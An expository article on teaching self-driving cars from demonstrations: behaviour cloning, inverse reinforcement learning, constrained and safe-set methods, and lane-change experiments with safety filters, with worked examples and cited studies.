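# Learning to drive from human demonstrations under safety constraints: inverse reinforcement learning and imitation with explicit safe sets

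## What is learned from human driving, and what a safe set is

Learning from demonstration programs a self-driving car with recordings of driving instead of hand-written rules. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a stretch of road, together with the driver's action in each state. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be a simulated expert. Researchers use the recordings in two main ways. Behaviour cloning trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward, a numerical score that the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing, and then searches for driving that scores well. Neither method includes a rule against collisions, so a car trained either way avoids them only as far as it has learned to from the recordings. Researchers therefore add explicit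 limits on what the car may do.

Cloning was the earliest method. ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s, and Nvidia's PilotNet of 2016 both used it to turn camera images directly into steering. A clone copes badly once it drifts, so PilotNet's engineers added artificially shifted and rotated camera views to teach the network to recover, according to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes cloning as still the dominant way to train planners that go straight from sensor data to a planned path.

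### One car following another

In a simple example, the ego vehicle, the car whose behaviour is to be learned or controlled, follows another car in a single lane. The state $s$ can consist of the gap between the bumpers, the ego speed and the speed of the car in front. The action $a$ is the ego vehicle's acceleration, which is negative under braking. Over a short time step, the gap changes with the difference between the two speeds, and the ego speed changes with the acceleration. Nobody knows exactly what the driver in front will do, so the state and action determine only a probability for each possible next state $s'$, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$.

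A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The rule "keep two seconds behind the car ahead" becomes a policy once it is translated into an acceleration for every gap and pair of speeds. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step, for instance by adding points for progress and subtracting points for harsh braking.

States, actions, transition probabilities and reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, form a Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found it to be by far the most popular framework for IRL. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it can expect to collect:

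$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for the policy with the highest value. The methods below start from driving that already exists.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

To clone a driver, an engineer collects pairs of recorded states $s$ and actions $a$ and chooses a model for the policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network. The engineer then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recordings. For example, if the driver braked gently at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap, the policy should brake gently in that state. The procedure needs no reward and no simulator, which accounts for much of its appeal.

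The training data contain only states that the demonstrator reached, but on the road the policy's own past actions determine the next state. If the policy brakes a little late, the gap to the car ahead becomes shorter than any in the recordings. The policy then has less relevant data for its next prediction, and its next error is likely to be larger. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift.

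Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, its expected cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$, roughly because the first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps and raise the cost of every step after it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) takes this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 40, whereas errors that each affected only one step would add at most 0.2. The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach it.

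Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The policy drives, an expert labels every state it visited with the right action, the new pairs join the training data, and the policy trains again. The extra cost then grows only as $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the policy's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a car brakes late, $u$ stays small as long as the expert can still recover, and becomes large once no driver could.

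The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound measures error by whether actions match exactly, but steering and acceleration are continuous, and a network that outputs a real number almost never matches exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even if the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the system damps small disturbances by itself. They also found that policies can avoid this exponential growth by committing to several actions at a time or drawing actions from a richer distribution, and that plain cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path.

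The theorem concerns constructed problems, so it doesn't show how badly real planners drift. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this drift at junctions. One planner's intended path left a 1 m corridor around the human driver's path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's poses, and on 12% when it drove on from its own states. Four current planners succeeded in 86–95% of turns on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that tests plans from states the human driver reached or came close to. When these four and two others drove by themselves in simulators rebuilt from real recordings, the six completed 36% of turns on average, even though the scoring was more lenient. Some of the six had received reward-based training on top of imitation, but most such training still uses recorded states.

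Training on the policy's own states helps. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that completed 19% of turns in one simulator and raised its completion rate to 51% with recorded driving, then to 76% with DAgger inside the simulator. Labelling the states that the policy itself reached accounts for only part of the gain, since the rate drops by 9 points without those labels.

### Inferring the reward

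IRL starts from the observation that people drive well without being able to say what they are optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example of a task where the right trade-off between several aims is hard to write down. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w^\top \phi(s,a)$. In car following, the features could be the gap, the deviation from the speed limit and the squared acceleration. The engineer chooses the features, and the algorithm finds the weights $w$.

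Even so, demonstrations do not uniquely determine the weights. A reward of zero everywhere makes all driving equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Doubling every weight does not change which driving is best. A driver who holds a steady 40 m gap at 20 m/s may want a two-second gap or may want to avoid braking, and on a quiet road both aims produce the same recording. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first analysed the problem, characterises the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

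Abbeel and Ng got round the difficulty by matching features instead of recovering the true weights. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the discounted feature totals that a policy collects on average. For any weights of length at most 1,

$$|w^\top \mu(\pi) - w^\top \mu(\pi^*)| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi^*) \rVert$$

so a policy whose totals lie within a small distance of the demonstrator's is worth nearly as much as the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, set out step by step, looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and stops when the margin is negligible. The guarantee reaches exactly as far as the features do. If they record speed, acceleration and jerk (the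 rate at which acceleration changes), a policy can match all three and still drive into the car in front.

Feature matching is ambiguous as well. An average gap of 30 m can come from a steady 30 m or from lurching between 10 m and 50 m. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics: among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, take the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. That distribution has the form

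$$p(\xi \mid w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \exp\big(w^\top f(\xi)\big)$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory, $f(\xi)$ its feature totals, and $Z(w)$ the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Imperfect driving therefore has a place in the model, as something less probable. The formula is exact when actions fully determine what happens next. With random outcomes Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little influence on behaviour. In dense traffic that is a lot to assume.

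Learning means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_w L = \tilde f - \mathbb{E}_{p(\xi \mid w)}[f(\xi)]$$

that is, the demonstrated features minus the features that the current model expects. Say the recorded drivers keep an average gap of 36 m and the model with its present weights expects 24 m. The gradient for the gap feature is then $+12$, the weight on the gap goes up, and long gaps become more probable. When the two averages agree, the learning stops.

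In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied this to how people choose routes, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips kept out of training, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. $Z(w)$ is harder to compute for pedals and steering than for road segments, because the possible trajectories form a continuum. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, replaced it with a sum over sampled trajectories. They learned from human driving at roundabouts, with 80 recordings of free driving and 150 of pairs of cars at a merge. Their features were speed relative to the limit, acceleration, jerk and the predicted distance to the other car. They built the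 samples only on collision-free paths, so collision avoidance came from the sampler and did not have to be learned in the weights.

Adversarial imitation, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, needs no hand-picked features. A classifier learns to distinguish state–action pairs in the demonstrations from those the current policy produces. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, with a high reward wherever the classifier rates its driving as probably the demonstrator's. The classifier trains again on the new driving, and the two steps alternate until the classifier does no better than chance. Because the policy drives in a simulator as it trains, it reaches the states that its own errors lead to, and Simchowitz and colleagues list such interaction as one way to avoid compounding error. However, the classifier measures resemblance, and a policy that crashes once in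 a thousand drives can resemble a careful driver very closely.

### What careful drivers leave out of the data

Good drivers seldom come near a collision, so their recordings contain many examples of ordinary driving but very few near the edge of danger, where a safety limit would have to be. If no recording at 20 m/s shows a gap shorter than 12 m, we cannot tell from the data alone whether drivers consider shorter gaps dangerous or just unpleasant. Some methods try to infer the limit from demonstrations, which requires further assumptions.

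The problem appears in the maximum entropy gradient when a feature equals 1 for a trajectory that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. No demonstration crashes, so the feature's demonstrated average is 0, and the gradient for its weight is minus the model's probability of crashing. Each update lowers the weight, by less as crashes become rarer in the model, and no finite value is optimal. The final weight depends on when the engineer stops training or how strongly a regularization term holds the weights near zero, so it does not measure how much worse than a late arrival the drivers would consider a crash. If the sampler has removed every crash beforehand, the gradient is zero from the start and the recordings do not determine the weight at all.

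Rowe and colleagues illustrate a case in which a cloned planner approached a car that was slowing to a stop, kept to a fast, straight plan and ran into it. They attribute this to the training data containing few of the moments before such a stop. They also compared a planner trained on human paths with one of the same design that had learned in simulation from a simulated expert, without human paths. The average collision speed was 5.27 m/s for the human-trained planner and 1.95 m/s for the other. Their overall driving scores were close, at 35.7 and 38.5 respectively, and the human-trained planner did better in the hardest scenarios, apparently because it drove fast enough to outrun cars that were steering at it. In earlier staged tests that Gao and colleagues cite, with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, the 2023 planners UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs. Staged tests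 exaggerate how often such situations occur, but safety limits are meant to handle them.

### Penalties and constraints

The simplest way to put safety in by hand is a penalty, a negative reward for unsafe behaviour that is added to the other rewards. This lets the driver trade safety for other gains. If each second saved earns 1 point and a crash loses 100, then a manoeuvre that saves five seconds is worth doing at any crash probability below 5%. The simulated expert of Rowe and colleagues learned from a weighted sum of this kind, with terms for collisions, leaving the road and comfort. They drew the weights at random for each simulated car to get both cautious and aggressive drivers from a single policy.

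A hard constraint is a limit that must hold at every step, no matter how much reward the car gives up to meet it. For example, the gap must always stay above zero, even if violating this limit would save time.

Between the two stands the expected constraint, also called a soft constraint, which must hold on average over episodes. Its usual setting is the constrained Markov decision process: an ordinary Markov decision process with a second function $C(s,a) \ge 0$, the safety cost, and a budget $\kappa$. The task is to find

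$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \kappa$$

Let $C$ be 1 at a crash and 0 otherwise, let a crash end the episode, and leave out the discount. The left side of the constraint is then the probability of a crash in an episode, and $\kappa = 0.001$ permits a crash in one in a thousand episodes. Because the constraint limits only the average over episodes, a policy that never crashes in dry weather but often crashes in rain can satisfy it if rain is rare enough.

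Algorithms commonly solve this problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty, raising its weight while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below. The engineer sets a tolerable crash rate and the algorithm finds the penalty weight, but the policy can exceed the limit during training. With $\kappa = 0$ the expected constraint becomes a hard one in theory, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one, but no finite number of test episodes can confirm that the average is zero.

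A program can also enforce a limit by testing each plan before the car follows it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that removing such a test raised collisions on 36 simulated routes from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. The test protects the car only to the extent that the plan correctly predicts the next few seconds. In the same experiment, removing the term that rewards progress cut collisions to 2, but it also cut completed routes from 22 to 15.

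### The failure set and the safe set

A car that obeys a hard constraint against collisions at every step for as long as it can may still crash, because the constraint doesn't exclude states from which a collision is unavoidable.

The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, these are the states with no gap left. The safe set contains the states from which some available sequence of actions still avoids failure. A car at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 20 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s², that is $400/10 = 40$ m. When this car is 30 m from the obstacle, it has not yet crashed, but it has already left the safe set, because even with full braking it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s.

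A program that checks only whether the next state is a collision detects the danger far too late. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s covers 2 m per step, so the check passes at 30 m, 20 m and 10 m, and first fails with about 2 m to go. Braking then slows the car only to 19.5 m/s before impact. To prevent the crash, the program must keep the car inside the safe set, which here means always keeping the gap larger than the stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$. Control theorists call the states outside the largest possible safe set the backward reachable tube, because they find it by working backwards from failure. A control barrier function limits how fast the car may approach the boundary of the safe set at each moment.

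Every safe set depends on assumptions. The 40 m boundary is correct only if the brakes act at once and the car cannot swerve. A half-second delay in braking adds 10 m, and a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s² moves the boundary to about 67 m.

Other road users matter even more. Suppose the obstacle is instead a car that is also travelling at 20 m/s. If that car will never brake, any gap is safe. If it may brake at up to 8 m/s², it can stop within 25 m, and the ego vehicle, which needs 40 m, must stay more than 15 m behind. The ego vehicle is therefore inside the safe set at 30 m behind the moving car, but outside it at the same speed and distance from a parked one. A recording of a driver who follows at 30 m contains the gap and the speeds, but not what the driver was assuming about the car in front.

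## Learning lane-change rewards with unsafe actions removed

A program can keep a car inside a safe set by letting the policy choose only from a list of safe actions in each state. In *Sampling-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Safety Constraints* (2021), Fischer, Eyberg and colleagues combined such a list with maximum entropy IRL. They studied only the decision to keep the lane, move left or move right on a simulated motorway. Their demonstrator was a simulated driver whose reward they had set, so they could compare the learned rewards with the true one, which is not possible with recordings of people.

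### A policy restricted to safe lane changes

The state consists of the ego speed, whether a lane exists on each side, and the distance and relative speed of up to six cars, the nearest one ahead and behind in each of three lanes. A separate rule-based module determines which lane changes are safe. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes a recent filter of this type, although it concerns trucks and uses no demonstrations. The filter forbids moves off the road and requires enough distance to the vehicle ahead in the current lane and to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. In the system of Fischer and colleagues, lower-level controllers handle steering and speed. They follow the car in front much like adaptive cruise control, so keeping the lane always counts as safe.

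The policy comes from soft reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, to the ordinary reward. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. This suits maximum entropy IRL, which also models the driver's choices as partly random. The program learns a Q-value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the total discounted reward, bonus included, that the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. After each simulated step it computes a target

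$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})} \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s_{t+1},a')}{\alpha}\Big)$$

and moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards it. Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the list of safe actions in state $s$. This is the soft Bellman update. The term with the logarithm is a soft maximum, which approaches the largest Q-value on the list as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. The policy uses the same list:

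$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)} \ \text{ if } a \in \mathcal{A}(s), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the Q-values are 1.2 for moving left, 1.0 for keeping the lane and 0.9 for moving right. If all three actions are safe, the ego vehicle moves left 84% of the time and the soft maximum is 1.22. If another car in the left lane is too close, the module removes the left move. The ego vehicle then keeps its lane 73% of the time and moves right 27% of the time, and the soft maximum falls to 1.03. Through the target $y_t$, this drop also lowers the Q-value of the action that led to this state.

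Removing unsafe actions has the same effect as giving each one a Q-value of minus infinity. It is therefore the limiting case of a penalty, one so large that no gain in speed can outweigh it.

As a side effect, the entropy bonus favours staying in the centre lane behind a slower vehicle, because a car there often has three safe actions, while a car in the middle of overtaking may have only one. Fischer and colleagues were surprised to find that agents with a larger $\alpha$ changed lanes less often, although their driving was more random. Agents with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 1 collected as much ordinary reward as an agent trained without the bonus, but agents with $\alpha = 10$ collected less.

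### Removing unsafe actions only at execution

A simpler design trains the policy without constraints and filters out unsafe actions only when the car drives. The car can then make poor choices well before it meets any danger. Suppose the car must choose between two routes. Route A leads to a state with an unsafe action worth 10 and a safe action worth 4. Route B leads to a state with a safe action worth 6. Unconstrained training values A at 10 and B at 6, so the car takes A, where the filter blocks the unsafe action and the car gets 4. If the training update also leaves out the unsafe action, A is worth only 4, so the car takes B and gets 6.

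The car is safe in both cases, but in the first it loses 2 points because it chose its route based on a value that the filter would always prevent it from collecting.

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) used a small decision tree of this kind to prove that filtering at execution does not always give the best safe policy. In their tree, the unsafe path returns 3, the filtered policy gets 1, and a policy trained with the constraint gets 2. Imitation learners can make the same mistake, and the next section covers a theorem about its consequences.

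In traffic, training an agent with its rules instead of applying them only at execution can make a large difference. Kalweit and colleagues trained lane-change agents on 500,000 recorded steps of random driving in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. The agents had to change lane safely, keep right when there was room, and make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. When the rules were applied only at execution, the agent never changed lane in any of ten training runs. The agent trained with the rules obeyed all of them and drove close to its desired speed. The test shows how badly a policy can fail when many of the actions it learned to rely on are unavailable, but it does not isolate the effect of a safety filter, because two of the three rules concern traffic law and comfort.

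They also tried two methods of penalizing violations of the keep-right and comfort rules, each with 50 random settings. The settings gave either fast driving with many violations or slow driving with few.

### Inferring the reward on a simulated ring road

In the test of Fischer and colleagues, the true reward for each step was

$$r(s,a) = \frac{v}{24\ \text{m/s}} - p \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{lane change}}(a)$$

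where $v$ is the ego speed, 24 m/s is the speed limit and the last factor is 1 if the car changes lane and 0 otherwise. The simulated expert used $p = 1$. Ignoring the discount, it gains from a lane change only if the move adds more than 24 m/s in total over the following steps, for instance by letting it drive 3 m/s faster for more than eight steps. The learner received the two features, speed and lane changes, and had to find their weights $w$.

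The maximum entropy model needs one alteration to include the constraint. Its normalising term $Z(w)$, called the partition function, now covers only feasible trajectories, those whose every action is on the safe list:

$$Z(w) = \int_{\mathcal{C}} \exp\big(w^\top f(\xi)\big)\, d\xi, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \{\xi : a_t \in \mathcal{A}(s_t) \text{ for all } t\}$$

An unsafe trajectory has probability zero whatever the reward weights are. The reward therefore doesn't need a crash weight, which careful demonstrations could not have determined anyway. The reward only has to explain how the expert chose among safe actions.

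Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, the current policy drives in the simulator and produces 400 short trajectories, and the program uses their average features to adjust the reward weights, as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. In the second, the policy trains for another 1,000 iterations on the adjusted reward, using the restricted soft Bellman update. Fischer and colleagues found that the policy did not have to converge before the next adjustment.

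The road was a three-lane, 1,000 m ring simulated in SUMO. It held 30 to 60 cars in training, or one car every 50 to 100 m in each lane, and 60 to 90 in testing. The expert supplied 20,000 demonstrations of five steps each, a number chosen to be large enough that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Fischer and colleagues compared the plain method with relative entropy IRL and guided cost learning, which both estimate $Z$ by importance sampling. All three used the same safe lists. The averages below cover all the traffic densities.

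| Driver | Mean speed (m/s) | Share of steps with a lane change | Lane changes relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | 15.29 | 0.057 | |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 15.34 | 0.059 | +3.1% |
| Relative entropy IRL | 15.52 | 0.110 | +93% |
| Guided cost learning | 14.70 | 0.040 | −30% |

Mean speed differs by at most 4%, so comparing speeds alone would have missed most of the error. Total reward can also be misleading. Guided cost learning scored well on the expert's true reward even though its driving was clearly different from the expert's, because its slower driving came with fewer penalized lane changes.

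Fischer and colleagues also tried richer reward models with the plain method. A neural network with one hidden layer came closest to the expert's policy, closer even than the two-weight formula that could represent the true reward exactly. They suggest that the extra parameters make it easier to capture long-term effects. A network with two hidden layers did worse.

### Why importance sampling fails here

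Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel applied it to IRL in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), so that the program could keep improving the reward while the policy was still only partly trained. If the sampling policy produces trajectory $\xi$ with probability $q(\xi)$, then

$$Z(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(w^\top f(\xi))}{q(\xi)}\right]$$

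A trajectory that the policy rarely produces gets a large weight because it represents others that the sample missed. Relative entropy IRL, which Abdeslam Boularias, Jens Kober and Jan Peters introduced in 2011, multiplies the weight by the trajectory's probability under a baseline policy. In the main comparison, this baseline was a behaviour clone of the expert.

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) had already warned that the estimate can vary wildly if the sampling policy misses some trajectories with high reward. Fischer and colleagues also found a systematic error. They gave each algorithm the true reward and samples from the expert's own policy, so a correct method should have had nothing left to adjust.

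In those samples, the average speed was 0.72 of the limit, and 6.9% of steps contained a lane change. After guided cost learning weighted the same samples, the averages were 0.89 and 18%. The algorithm therefore moves the weights away from the true reward, as if that reward caused too many lane changes, which is consistent with the 30% shortfall in the table. With relative entropy IRL and the cloned baseline, the weighted average for lane changes was slightly too low, at 5.9%, which would push the learned reward toward favoring them more.

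Fischer and colleagues trace the distortion to the difference between light and dense traffic. On an open road, all three actions are usually safe and about equally good. If the car picks each with probability 1/3, any sequence of five actions has probability $1/3^5 = 1/243$. In a jam, keeping the lane may be the only safe action at all five steps, so that sequence has probability 1. Dividing by these probabilities gives the open-road trajectory 243 times the weight of the one in the jam. If the car drives at the speed limit on the open road and at half the limit in the jam, the total rewards are 5 and 2.5, and exponentiating them multiplies the weight ratio by about another 12. The open-road trajectory then has about 3,000 times the weight, so the jam barely affects the weighted average.

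The car in the jam started there, so it did not choose a slow trajectory over a fast one. A fairer calculation would compare each trajectory only with others from the same starting point. Wu and colleagues did this for human driving at roundabouts by giving each demonstration its own partition function, which covered only trajectories with the same start and goal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a related theoretical result. It shows that a variant of guided cost learning with one partition function for all starting states recovers the true reward only if every state is equally valuable at a given time. An open road and a jam are not equally valuable. A sufficiently flexible reward can absorb the difference and still produce the right policy, but two weights are probably too few.

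It is uncertain how much of the failure is due to the constraints, because Fischer and colleagues kept the safe lists on in every comparison. The lists make some trajectories far more probable than others, but a policy that had learned to avoid collisions through large penalties would also have few good options in a traffic jam. Their remedy, the plain method, works in either case. It samples from the policy trained on the current reward and weights every trajectory equally, but it requires retraining the policy after each adjustment to the reward.

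### Recovering the reward in a single solution

Retraining is expensive, and Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, found a way to avoid it. They assume that the expert picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the best policy. The action frequencies then reveal differences between Q-values:

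$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \log \pi^{E}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{E}(b \mid s)$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. Suppose the expert overtakes in 73% of cases and stays behind in 27%. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so overtaking is worth 1 point more in the long run. If the states that follow overtaking have a discounted value of 5.0 and those that follow staying behind have a value of 4.5, the future accounts for 0.5 of that point. The immediate reward for overtaking must be higher by the other 0.5.

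For $n$ actions, the same reasoning gives $n$ linear equations for the rewards in each state. If the task has an end, the program starts from the final states, where no future value remains, and works backwards, solving the equations once for each state. If the task has no end, it repeats the calculation until the values barely change. In either case it solves the decision problem once, whereas maximum entropy IRL solves it again for every guess at the reward.

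On a grid-world benchmark with 1.7 million recorded steps, the exact version of the new method took under two minutes. Its policy fell short of the best possible value by 0.09, compared with 11.58 for maximum entropy IRL after eight hours. The data favoured the new method because they came from an expert that behaved exactly as it assumes. With 256 demonstrations or fewer, a maximum entropy method with a neural network generalised better.

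For driving, Kalweit and colleagues replaced the exact equations with neural networks, one of which estimates the expert's action probabilities. They then added constraints that the expert had never followed. The program learns the reward from the expert's unconstrained choices, and at the same time it learns a second set of Q-values with the update

$$Q^{\mathcal{C}}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q^{\mathcal{C}}(s,a) + \eta\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} Q^{\mathcal{C}}(s',a')\Big)$$

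where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{A}(s')$ contains only the actions that meet the new rules. The car drives by these second Q-values. In the method of Fischer and colleagues, by contrast, the expert and the learner obey the same constraints.

The test modelled a move from American to German motorways. The expert was a simulated agent that had learned to drive smoothly near 20 m/s without a keep-right rule. The learner had to adopt the expert's style but move right whenever there was a gap of at least 20 seconds. After training on 50,000 steps from the expert, it drove slightly slower than the expert and broke no rules in five training runs, each tested with 30 to 90 cars on a three-lane road. The policy cannot select an action that the rules exclude, so the small loss of speed is more informative than the absence of violations.

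Speed also held up well with only 1,000 steps, or about 30 minutes of driving. At the same rate, the 50,000 steps of the main test are roughly 25 hours.

The recovered reward is not unique, because adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state leaves the expert's action probabilities unchanged. The equations therefore leave one constant per state undetermined. If other traffic behaves as before, this ambiguity is harmless even when new rules remove some actions, since it changes the total reward of every policy from a given start by the same amount. If the other drivers change their behaviour, that amount can differ between policies. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves for expected constraints that a reward is guaranteed to transfer to new constraints and new transition probabilities only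 if the demonstrations determine it up to a single constant. In the German scenario the other cars also kept right, so the transition probabilities did change. The transfer succeeded there, but the theory does not guarantee that it would elsewhere.

### What the list of safe actions takes for granted

Both methods assume that the safety module is correct and that every state has at least one safe action. They satisfy the second assumption by treating lane keeping as always safe. Some other systems include an explicit fallback. For example, *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains. States where no action meets every rule need further measures.

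A car that keeps its lane can still leave the safe set if another car moves into the gap ahead. In the earlier case of two cars at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle had to stay more than 15 m behind. If another car cuts in 10 m ahead and brakes fully when no lane change is possible, keeping the lane leads to a collision. The module still lists that action as safe. Neither experiment included such cut-ins.

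Both experts were simulated, and human drivers do not keep to such lists. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that about a quarter of lane changes in recorded German and Chinese traffic left too little distance to the car behind, given a reaction time of one second. In tests on open roads, *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) found that both human drivers and commercial assistance systems started lane changes at distances below the regulatory requirement. Drivers behind them often accepted the short gap for a while instead of braking hard.

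In the model of Fischer and colleagues, a module with rules this strict would give a large share of human demonstrations a probability of zero. The program could still compute its gradient, but the averages it has to match would include manoeuvres its policy is not allowed to perform. An engineer could relax the rules, or discard those demonstrations and bias the data towards cautious drivers. Inverse Q-learning handles the mismatch more naturally because it infers the reward before it imposes the rules, but its driving test used no human data either. The closest test is in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, where Kalweit and colleagues trained an agent on about 5,000 human lane changes from highD, a public dataset of vehicle trajectories filmed by drones over German motorways. In simulation with 20 to 40 cars, the agent drove as well as one trained in the simulator, but the two differed more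 with 50 or more cars. The researchers wrote the reward formula by hand, so the recordings supplied examples of how traffic moves but no information about what the drivers wanted.

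## Imitating motorway drivers through a safety layer

A program can check each of three possible lane changes for safety, but it cannot check every value of acceleration, which varies continuously. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) instead check a grid of actions and prove that each check also covers the values around it. Their method, FAGIL (fail-safe adversarial generative imitation learner), trains a policy against a classifier, as in other adversarial imitation, but the policy's last step is a safety layer that replaces unsafe actions and stays in place during training. The demonstrations come from human drivers recorded on German motorways in the highD dataset.

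### Checking a grid of accelerations

Each action consists of a forward and a sideways acceleration. A neural network takes a bird's-eye image of the road and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The program samples a proposed action from this distribution, and the safety layer must then determine whether it is safe.

An action is safe if the ego vehicle still has some manoeuvre afterwards that avoids a collision whatever the other cars do. Let $d(s)$ be the negative of the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest car or road edge, so that it becomes positive only in a collision. The total safety cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

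$$w(s,a) = \min_{m}\ \max_{o}\ \max_{t'}\ d(s_{t'})$$

where $m$ ranges over the ego vehicle's later manoeuvres, $o$ over the possible motions of the other cars, and $t'$ over the remaining time steps. The action is safe if $w(s,a) \le 0$.

Geiger and Straehle's program tries only emergency braking and a few evasive manoeuvres, because searching all manoeuvres would take too long. The guarantee still holds, since one manoeuvre that works is enough, but the program rejects an action if only an untried manoeuvre could keep the car safe afterwards. For each of the other cars, the program computes a rectangle that grows with time and contains every position that car could reach within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. If an emergency manoeuvre stays on the road and clear of all the rectangles, it cannot lead to a collision as long as the other cars stay within those limits.

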